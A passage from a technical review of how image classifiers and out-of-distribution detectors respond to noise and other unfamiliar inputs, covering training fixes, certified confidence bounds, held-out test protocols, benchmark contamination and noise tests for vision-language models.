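| Real test images | 99.1 / 98.7 / 98.6 | 98.0 / 97.7 / 97.8 | 94.9 / 94.6 / 94.8 | 75.1 / 73.4 / 72.8 |
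| Noise | 46.3 / 10.0 / 10.0 | 72.0 / 10.0 / 10.0 | 82.5 / 10.0 / 10.0 | 61.4 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Adversarial noise | 100.0 / 10.2 / 16.2 | 100.0 / 94.6 / 10.1 | 100.0 / 98.5 / 11.2 | 100.0 / 98.5 / 1.3 |
| Adversarial examples | 99.9 / 98.7 / 85.4 | 100.0 / 99.5 / 36.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 63.3 | 99.9 / 99.9 / 86.3 |

On plain noise, networks trained with CEDA and ACET both assigned equal probability to every class, so a test using only plain noise would not distinguish the two methods. On adversarial noise, the CIFAR-10 network trained with CEDA averaged 98.5% confidence, higher than on real photographs, and its AUROC was 0.03, compared with 0.999 for ACET.

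Test error hardly changed. The largest increase was 0.77 percentage points, for CEDA on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, CEDA misclassified 23 more of the 10,000 digits. Hein and colleagues trained one network per method and dataset, so differences this small could come from the random starting weights.

CEDA's success against adversarial noise on MNIST may well be genuine, although its failure on the other three datasets raises the possibility of gradient masking. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, ran a stronger set of attacks on an MNIST network trained with the CEDA loss on photographs, and the network still separated digits from altered uniform noise perfectly.

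ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, which it never used in training. The next table, in the same format, shows that its effect on other kinds of unfamiliar image varied much more.

| Unfamiliar images | MNIST networks | SVHN networks | CIFAR-10 networks | CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 65.4 / 37.3 / 23.9 | – | – | – |
| Handwritten letters | 82.1 / 78.7 / 75.2 | – | – | – |
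| Grey CIFAR-10 | 49.2 / 10.5 / 10.1 | – | – | – |
| SVHN | – | – | 80.0 / 32.7 / 26.3 | 57.0 / 29.0 / 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 73.2 / 55.1 / 43.5 | – | 56.0 / 54.7 / 53.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 73.0 / 52.7 / 41.4 | 76.4 / 76.1 / 76.4 | – |
| Photographs of classrooms | – | 72.2 / 36.4 / 14.8 | 73.8 / 73.5 / 74.5 | 59.2 / 58.1 / 55.4 |
| ImageNet subset | – | 72.5 / 57.4 / 36.8 | 75.7 / 74.9 / 74.4 | 53.1 / 50.4 / 49.2 |

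The CIFAR-10 networks' confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, but their confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at about 76% however they were trained.

### A rubbish class or uniform targets

CEDA keeps the original outputs and flattens them. The older approach adds a rubbish class and labels the unwanted training images with it. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, compared this approach with training for equal probabilities, using the loss

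$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x)$$

on each unwanted image, where $K$ is the number of real classes. This loss is lowest when every class has probability $1/K$, as is CEDA's penalty. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the difference between the two losses as typically minor in practice.

Dhamija and colleagues object that a rubbish class forces the network to map all unwanted images to one region of its feature space, even if they have little in common. With uniform targets, an unwanted image can share features with a real class as long as those features are weak. If the last layer has no biases, a feature vector of zeros makes all the logits equal. Their second loss, Objectosphere, therefore adds a penalty on the length of an unwanted image's feature vector and another on real images whose feature vectors are too short.

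The unwanted training images were handwritten letters in the MNIST experiments and images from half of CIFAR-100's broad categories in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The table gives the share of real test images that the network classified correctly with confidence above the threshold, when the threshold let through 1% of the unfamiliar images. Higher values are better.

| Real classes | Unfamiliar test images | Ordinary network | Rubbish class | Uniform targets | Objectosphere |
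|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |

Uniform targets clearly beat the rubbish class on digits. On CIFAR-10, the two approaches did about equally well with CIFAR-100 images, but uniform targets did worse than no repair with house numbers. These tests didn't include noise, so they give only indirect evidence about which approach would handle it better.

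The choice of unwanted images mattered too. An MNIST network trained with letters could reject photographs, but one trained with photographs couldn't reject letters. Letters are harder to tell from digits than photographs are, so a network has to learn finer distinctions to reject them. Noise is the easiest of the three to tell from digits, which helps explain why training on it can leave confidence on handwritten letters almost unchanged.

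### Proven limits on confidence

Unlike a failed search, a proof can rule out confident images near a noise sample, but only within the region that it covers.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained such a proof by adding two density models to an ordinary classifier. One estimates the density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ of the training images at $x$, and the other estimates the density $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ of images in general. If $q_k(x)$ is the ordinary softmax probability, the new probability of class $k$ is

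$$p_k(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,q_k(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Each density is a sum of 100 bell curves, and the curves are wider in the density for images in general. Far from the training data, the narrower curves fade faster, so $p_{\text{out}}$ dominates and the probability of every class approaches $1/K$. The softmax inside the model can still approach certainty there, as the ReLU theorem predicts, but it no longer affects the result.

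The formula also limits confidence throughout a region. If $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ is never above $b$ there, then confidence can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1+Kb}{1+b}.$$

With ten classes, keeping confidence at or below 11% requires $b$ to be at most about 0.011. Meinke and Hein took 200 uniform noise images and computed the largest region around each in which the confidence of their model, CCU, stayed within 11% (1.1% for CIFAR-100). They then searched the same regions for images that other networks classified with high confidence, using 500 steps and 50 restarts. For ordinary networks on all five datasets, every search found an image with higher confidence than the median real image. The result was the same for outlier exposure, which trains a network to give uniform probabilities on a large collection of unrelated photographs.

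CCU could not fail this test, because its own proof determined the regions tested. The comparison shows how badly the other networks fail there, but it isn't a neutral ranking. The paper also says the guarantee does not reduce accuracy, which is roughly true except on CIFAR-100, where test error rose from 23.3% to 25.9%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a guarantee into the network's training instead. Their method, GOOD, calculates how much each internal value could change if every pixel changed by up to $\epsilon$. For example, if a unit computes $2a - b$ and both inputs can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, its output must lie between $2(0.4)-0.6=0.2$ and $2(0.6)-0.4=0.8$. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives an upper limit on the difference between any two logits. If no logit can exceed another by more than 1, confidence with ten classes can't exceed $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or about 23%.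 Training then lowers these limits for unrelated photographs.

GOOD's guarantees extended to noise, although it never trained on noise. The table gives AUROC calculated with the highest confidence the proof allows around each unfamiliar image, so the true worst-case AUROC can't be lower. GOOD-100 applies the worst-case penalty to every unrelated photograph, and GOOD-80 only to the easiest 80%.

| Network | Largest pixel change | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, GOOD | Guaranteed AUROC, uniform noise |
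|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GOOD-100 | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 1.00 |
| SVHN, GOOD-100 | 0.03 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD-80 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 0.953 |

The CIFAR-10 guarantee covers only very small changes, of less than three of the 255 steps in an image file. It also weakens on more realistic inputs. For CIFAR-100 photographs, GOOD-80's guaranteed AUROC was 0.42, too low to rule out ranking worse than chance. Applying the penalty to every training photograph raised this to 0.54, but the AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs fell to 0.70, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary network. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) aims for the same kind of guarantee without harming performance on the original task.

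Bayesian methods offer a different guarantee, about inputs very far from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* shows that treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough to produce the limit below 100% described earlier. To see how high that limit can be, take a common approximation for two classes, which replaces the logit gap $m$ with

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}},$$

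where $v$ is the variance of the gap. Suppose $m = 2\alpha$ and $v = \alpha^2$ for an input scaled by $\alpha$. Confidence is 84% at $\alpha = 1$ and levels off at 96%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* adds a term whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. With $v = \alpha^3$, confidence at $\alpha = 100$ is 58%, and it continues to fall toward 50%. The correction works on an already trained Bayesian network at low cost. But it guarantees flat probabilities only in the limit, and images with valid pixel values may never get that far from the data.

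### Warm-up on random noise

The methods so far use noise or other unwanted images alongside the real ones. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) instead trained a network first on standard Gaussian noise with random labels, drawing new noise and labels at every step, and then trained it normally on photographs.

Because a random label has nothing to do with the image, the average loss on a noise image $x$ is $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k(x)$, which is the uniform-target loss. Meinke and Hein point out that averaging over all the labels directly gives the same result with less random variation. Warm-up is therefore uniform-target training on noise that stops before the real training begins.

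Cheon and Paik found that untrained networks were already overconfident on noise and favoured some classes. Warm-up brought their confidence close to chance. After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, networks that had a warm-up matched confidence to accuracy better than networks without one, and were less confident on SVHN images. The improvement was largest for deep networks with little training data.

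The networks were small, with two to six fully connected layers of 256 units, and trained on at most 32,000 photographs. The main test on unfamiliar images after this training used SVHN, so it doesn't establish whether confidence on *noise* stays low, and nothing in the later training keeps it low. Warm-up also leaves the architecture unchanged, so the ReLU theorem still applies to networks that use ReLUs.

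The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 as "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration". In its announcement, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, KAIST expects the method to apply to nearly all deep learning models. The 2024 experiments don't support a claim that broad, and Cheon and Paik acknowledged then that they had not validated the method on benchmarks or real applications. Warm-up takes little enough computation to be worth trying, but anyone who uses it should run the noise test again after the real training.

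### How training on the test noise spoils the test

A noise test uses a few kinds of image that belong to no class, and is meant to show how a classifier handles other such kinds. Once a network has trained on one of the kinds in the test, its score on that kind mostly measures how well the training worked. Generating new samples from different random seeds doesn't fix this, because the network has learned the properties that all samples of that kind share.

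In the table for CEDA and ACET, the training and test noise came from the same recipe, so the 10.0% scores are for a familiar kind of noise. Hein and colleagues saw this risk and included adversarial noise partly to detect it. Another of their experiments tested the networks on the enlarged and clipped uniform noise described earlier. Even with ACET training, the SVHN network gave more than 95% confidence to 50.2% of these images, although its confidence on the blurred noise averaged 10.0%.

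Meinke and Hein trained a version of ACET on photographs instead of noise. On CIFAR-100, it separated real images from uniform noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but on blurred noise its AUROC was 0.63, worse than the ordinary network's 0.73.

Training against one kind of search can also fail to protect against another. Meinke and Hein trained a second version of ACET on uniform noise, using a search that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. They then attacked both versions with searches that started from uniform noise but stayed within a region stretched along the directions in which the training images vary most. The table gives the share of searches that found an image with confidence above the median for real images.

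| Real classes | ACET trained around photographs | ACET trained around uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.0% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.5% | 96.5% |

Both versions had an AUROC of 1.00 on plain uniform noise, but the version trained on the test's own starting images did far worse, because its training had covered a region of a different shape. Distance also matters. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), an MNIST network trained with outlier exposure had an error score of 0 out of 100 on uniform and smooth noise, but scored 57 and 99.8 on two kinds of data far from the digits.

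The plain noise test remains informative for fixes that don't use noise, such as GOOD and mixup. Mixup trains a classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. *On Mixup Training* (2019) tested it on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training set. A classifier with temperature scaling was noticeably more overconfident on this noise than one trained with mixup, but less confident on real photographs of unfamiliar classes.

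### Holding back noise types and attack strengths

When training does use noise, the tester has to plan what to leave out before training starts.

1. List every noise recipe, collection of unwanted images and search that the training will use. Include anything used to choose settings or decide when to stop, because those choices also adapt the network to the test.
2. Hold back whole recipes. If training uses blurred noise, the final test could use a fitted Gaussian, unblurred shuffled images and clipped bright noise. A slightly different blur width is too similar to count as a new type.
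3. Keep some of the held-back recipes for choosing settings and the rest for the final score. Run the final test once.
4. Hold back search settings too. If training uses 40 steps within 0.3, test with several hundred steps and many restarts, at distances both below and above 0.3, and in a region of a different shape.
5. Include a search that doesn't depend on the network's own gradients, such as a hill climber or images built on another network.
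6. Run the same tests on an ordinary network, and report familiar and held-back noise separately.

The fifth step is especially important after noise training. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a large random starting change often moved an MNIST search into a region where the network's output was completely flat, so the search got stuck. Starting closer to the original noise can avoid this. Without images transferred from other networks, they would have significantly overestimated how robust some methods were.

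A network might be safer if it trained on every noise recipe, with none held back for testing. A developer can do this and still test the training method on unseen noise by rotating the recipes. With five kinds of noise, the developer trains five networks, each without one kind, and tests each network on the kind it missed. Dhamija and colleagues suggest a similar split for choosing the settings of their loss, with half of the unwanted classes used for training and the other half for testing. The developer can then train the final network on all five kinds and report the five held-back scores as an estimate of how the training method handles a new kind of noise. The final network's own scores on those five kinds can't provide this estimate, because it trained on all of them.

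## What a noise score says about other unfamiliar inputs

Testing on held-back noise shows how a classifier handles a new kind of noise, but a classifier in use is more likely to be given a clear photograph of something outside its list of classes. Low confidence on noise doesn't guarantee low confidence on those photographs. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on noise in the last section were still about 76% confident on CIFAR-100 photographs. Researchers have published noise scores beside photograph scores since 2016, and their results show that a classifier can do well on either test and poorly on the other.

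### Noise beside photographs, 2016 to 2018

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* gave out-of-distribution detection its name, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), and turned existing image collections into test sets for it. The baseline paper also tested noise, but describes its Gaussian noise only as random normal noise, without giving its mean or variance.

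| Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 0.99 | 83% |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters | 0.96 | 86% |
| MNIST | Printed letters | 0.85 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |

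Whether noise is an easy test depends on the type of noise and the network. On MNIST, uniform noise was easier to separate from digits than handwritten characters were, but Gaussian noise was harder. Noise was easier than scenes for the CIFAR-10 network but harder for the CIFAR-100 network.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced a detector called ODIN, which changes the confidence in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature of up to 1,000, and it moves every image one small step toward the class $k$ that the network already favours:

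$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ln p_k(x)\big).$$

ODIN changes each image slightly, whether real or unfamiliar, to raise the classifier's confidence. This helps tell the two apart because confidence tends to rise more on real images. A targeted noise test uses the same kind of step to cause errors.

The next table gives the FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar images accepted), first with plain confidence and then with ODIN. The photograph column averages five collections. The Gaussian noise is clipped, as described earlier.

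| Network | Training data | Photographs | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 37.1% → 6.1% | 23.5% → 0.0% | 12.3% → 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 39.0% → 21.9% | 1.6% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.5% → 34.5% | 88.3% → 0.5% | 95.4% → 0.2% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 76.9% → 50.6% | 98.2% → 0.1% | 99.2% → 1.0% |

With plain confidence on CIFAR-10, the Wide ResNet was far better than the DenseNet at rejecting noise and slightly worse at rejecting photographs. With ODIN, both CIFAR-100 networks rejected practically all the noise, but one still accepted half the photographs. The noise scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tuned ODIN's temperature and step size separately for each test set, using 1,000 of its images. They report that the choice of tuning images made little difference.

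*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) shows the opposite pattern. It introduced outlier exposure, the training on unrelated photographs mentioned earlier. Its test noise included Gaussian noise and Rademacher noise, in which every value is independently set to one of two extremes. The table gives AUROC before and after this training, with the range over several collections of photographs.

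| Training data | Gaussian noise | Rademacher noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.947 → 0.996 | 0.799 → 0.998 | 0.878–0.918 → 0.933–0.984 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.647 → 0.957 | 0.794 → 0.930 | 0.707–0.754 → 0.757–0.869 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.337 → 0.765 | 0.620 → 0.651 | 0.704–0.808 → 0.979–0.999 |

After training, the Tiny ImageNet classifier separated unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones almost perfectly but still did poorly on noise. A tester who saw only the noise score would have wrongly rejected the classifier as a detector of unknown objects. The CIFAR-100 classifier did well on noise, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs rose only from 0.754 to 0.757.

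Part of the Tiny ImageNet failure came from the scoring rule. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the largest probability with a score that uses all 200 class probabilities, the AUROC on Gaussian noise rose from 0.765 to 0.971. The network's outputs for noise already differed from its outputs for Tiny ImageNet images, but the largest probability alone didn't separate the two well.

AUROC is the better metric for comparing these papers because they define FPR95 in opposite ways. Hendrycks and colleagues treat unfamiliar images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of real images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. In the ODIN figures, it is the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of real ones.

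### Simple images as unit tests

*In or Out?* tests detectors of unfamiliar images with the equivalent of software unit tests, which each check one small part of a program. The simple synthetic images mentioned earlier come in 17 sets, and a good detector should fail none of them. The sets include uniform, Gaussian and Rademacher noise, shuffled ImageNet pictures, blurred noise, plain colours and stripes. Counting failed tests reveals failures that an average over all test images could hide, such as accepting every white image.

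NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", is the harder test that accompanies them. It has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, and the researchers inspected every photograph to make sure it showed nothing from ImageNet's thousand classes.

Several of the detectors that do best on photographs use the features in a network's next-to-last layer instead of its probabilities. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a covariance $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and measures how far an image's features $h$ lie from the nearest class mean $\mu_c$:

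$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

ViM (virtual logit matching) adds a logit that grows with the part of an image's features lying outside the main directions of the training features. This logit works like a rubbish class computed after training. A cosine detector uses only the angle between an image's features and the class means.

The table compares these detectors on a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, both pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Each entry is the FPR95, defined as for the ODIN figures, so lower is better.

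| Network and detector | NINCO photographs | Black | White | Rademacher noise | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, confidence | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, ViM | 32.6% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, confidence | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 49.6% | 100% | 100% | 42.5% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 100% | 41.2% | 0% |
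| ConvNeXt, cosine | 44.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On ConvNeXt, ViM detected photographs of unknown objects better than plain confidence did, but it accepted every black and every white image. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several such unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 models.

The geometry of the Mahalanobis distance may explain part of this. Suppose a network has 1,000 features and the fitted Gaussians are accurate. A real image's squared distance from its own class mean averages about 1,000, because each independent direction contributes about 1. A blank image may produce weak features that lie near the centre of all the classes. If the squared distance from there to the nearest class mean is 300, the detector ranks the blank image as more typical than almost any real photograph.

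The same detector can perform very differently on another network. On BiT-m, a large pretrained ResNet, plain confidence failed 11 of the 17 tests, including every test with unblurred noise, while Mahalanobis and ViM failed none. A noise score therefore applies to a network and scoring rule together, and changing either requires a new test.

### Do the two scores move together?

The same models were tested on both the unit tests and NINCO. An EfficientNet pretrained on about 300 million images passed all 17 unit tests when scored by plain confidence, yet it accepted 63.2% of the NINCO photographs. The pretrained ConvNeXt failed one unit test but accepted only 47.2%. A large CLIP model used as a classifier also passed every unit test with one scoring rule, and it accepted 67.1% of the photographs. Relative Mahalanobis had some of the best results on NINCO but poor ones on the unit tests.

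Some combinations do well on both. The ViT with the Mahalanobis detector passed every unit test and had the lowest average on NINCO, 27.5%, but its results varied widely between classes. It accepted 98% of pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of pictures of doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. A picture of a fur seal contains real evidence for "sea lion", so rejecting it requires a fine distinction between two animals. Noise tests don't measure that ability, because static contains no animal.

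A larger comparison, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (January 2026), tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed in how they were trained. Performance often varied most between models on the extreme and synthetic images, which are supposed to be the easy ones. The type of unfamiliar image also remained the largest source of variation, at about 40%, when the analysis left out the far or extreme images. Both findings are evidence against using one type of image to represent the rest.

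The study also tested whether simpler measures could predict overall detection performance. Accuracy on ordinary images was almost useless as a predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.04, and the accuracy of a model's confidence percentages was little better, at −0.17. Relationships that held within one group of models, such as adversarially trained ones, did not hold in others. This suggests that a relationship found in a few similar networks may not apply to all networks, although these figures don't directly measure the link between noise and photographs.

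### What current benchmarks include

Recent benchmarks use noise much less than benchmarks did in 2016. The widely used *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) divides its test sets into "near" sets, which resemble the training classes, and "far" sets. It gives more weight to near sets than earlier work did, on the grounds that most test sets in the literature were far.

Two surveys list the usual test sets for out-of-distribution detectors. For CIFAR classifiers, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) names CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near sets, and MNIST, SVHN, textures and places as far sets. For ImageNet classifiers, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) includes NINCO among the near sets and lists textures, MNIST and SVHN as far sets. Neither list includes pure noise, so a detector can have excellent benchmark results without being tested on static or a blank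 frame.

*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses the NINCO photographs and four other collections. It also uses ImageNet-C, where some pictures have added noise. That is a different test, because a noisy picture of a dog still shows a dog and the classifier should label it as one.

Unlike noise, the photographs in these benchmarks can contain objects from the training classes. The survey of CLIP-like models describes the common ImageNet test sets as rigorously filtered to remove those classes. But *In or Out?* examined 400 random images from each of several sets and found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the clear cases from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. Some were in the background, and some matched a class outright, such as a "hayfield" picture that shows ImageNet's "hay".

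This contamination penalises good classifiers. A vision transformer that correctly recognised oranges behind a flying fox was counted as making a false acceptance, while a weaker network that called the animal a squirrel monkey was not penalised because its confidence was low. Removing the contaminated pictures more than halved the measured error in some cases. Uniform noise does not need to be checked for familiar objects.

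### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes its answer in words. It has no fixed list of classes, so testers can't calculate a confident-label rate, but they can still show it noise and ask what is in the picture.

*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) describes such a test with Gaussian noise and questions whose correct answer was "no". When asked to locate an object, the models correctly answered "no" about 69% to 72% of the time. When asked about the object indirectly, through the visual context, they did so about 15% or 16% of the time. The picture was noise in both cases, so the gap was mostly due to the wording of the questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

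Noise may have little to do with the wrong answers. In the same study, one model gave almost no attention to the image while writing its answers about ordinary pictures, which suggests that it relied on the text. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses a related effect called a "mirage", in which a vision-language model confidently, and often correctly, answers a question about an image it was never given. A noise test of these models should therefore include the same questions with no image. If the answers hardly change, the fault is not specific to noise.

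The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a correct answer. A workable rule is that the answer passes if it reports no object or scene beyond the noise itself. For the question "What does this picture show?", the rule gives these results:

| Answer | Count as |
|---|---|
| "Random coloured dots" or "television static" | Pass |
| "I can't make out any object" | Pass |
| "Static, or possibly a snowy field" | Ambiguous |
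| "A snowy field" | Failure |

A leading question such as "What colour is the dog?" needs a stricter rule, because "grey" names no new object but implies that there is a dog. An answer should pass only if it rejects that assumption. The test also needs real pictures with and without dogs as controls, since a model that always answers that it sees nothing would get a perfect score on noise. Answers can vary between attempts, so it's best to ask each question several times and report the failure rate for each wording separately.

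### When the test is worth running

Noise and other simple images make it easy to find glaring faults, such as a detector that accepts every blank image. *In or Out?* points out that a broken or covered camera could produce black, white or grey images, but cites no recorded incidents.

If noise images are rare, fixing a classifier's errors on them may prevent few mistakes. Suppose that among 100,000 images, 1,000 show unknown objects and one is pure noise. Stopping the classifier from accepting noise would prevent at most one error, while reducing the share of unknown objects it accepts from 60% to 50% would prevent 100 errors.

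However, camera faults usually affect many frames in a row. At 30 frames a second, an hour of static produces 108,000 bad frames. If the classifier gives them all the same confident label, averaging over successive frames won't help. For a fixed camera that runs unattended, that failure could matter more than a year of occasional unknown objects.

A noise score is also easy to improve without improving anything else. *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) started with a classifier that accepted more than 99% of both Gaussian and uniform noise when judged by its plain confidence. A linear correction based on the network's features cut both figures to 0.01%. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on real pictures distorted with noise, but it quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of unfamiliar image. A large improvement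 on noise is therefore weak evidence of a better detector until someone has tested the detector on photographs like NINCO's.
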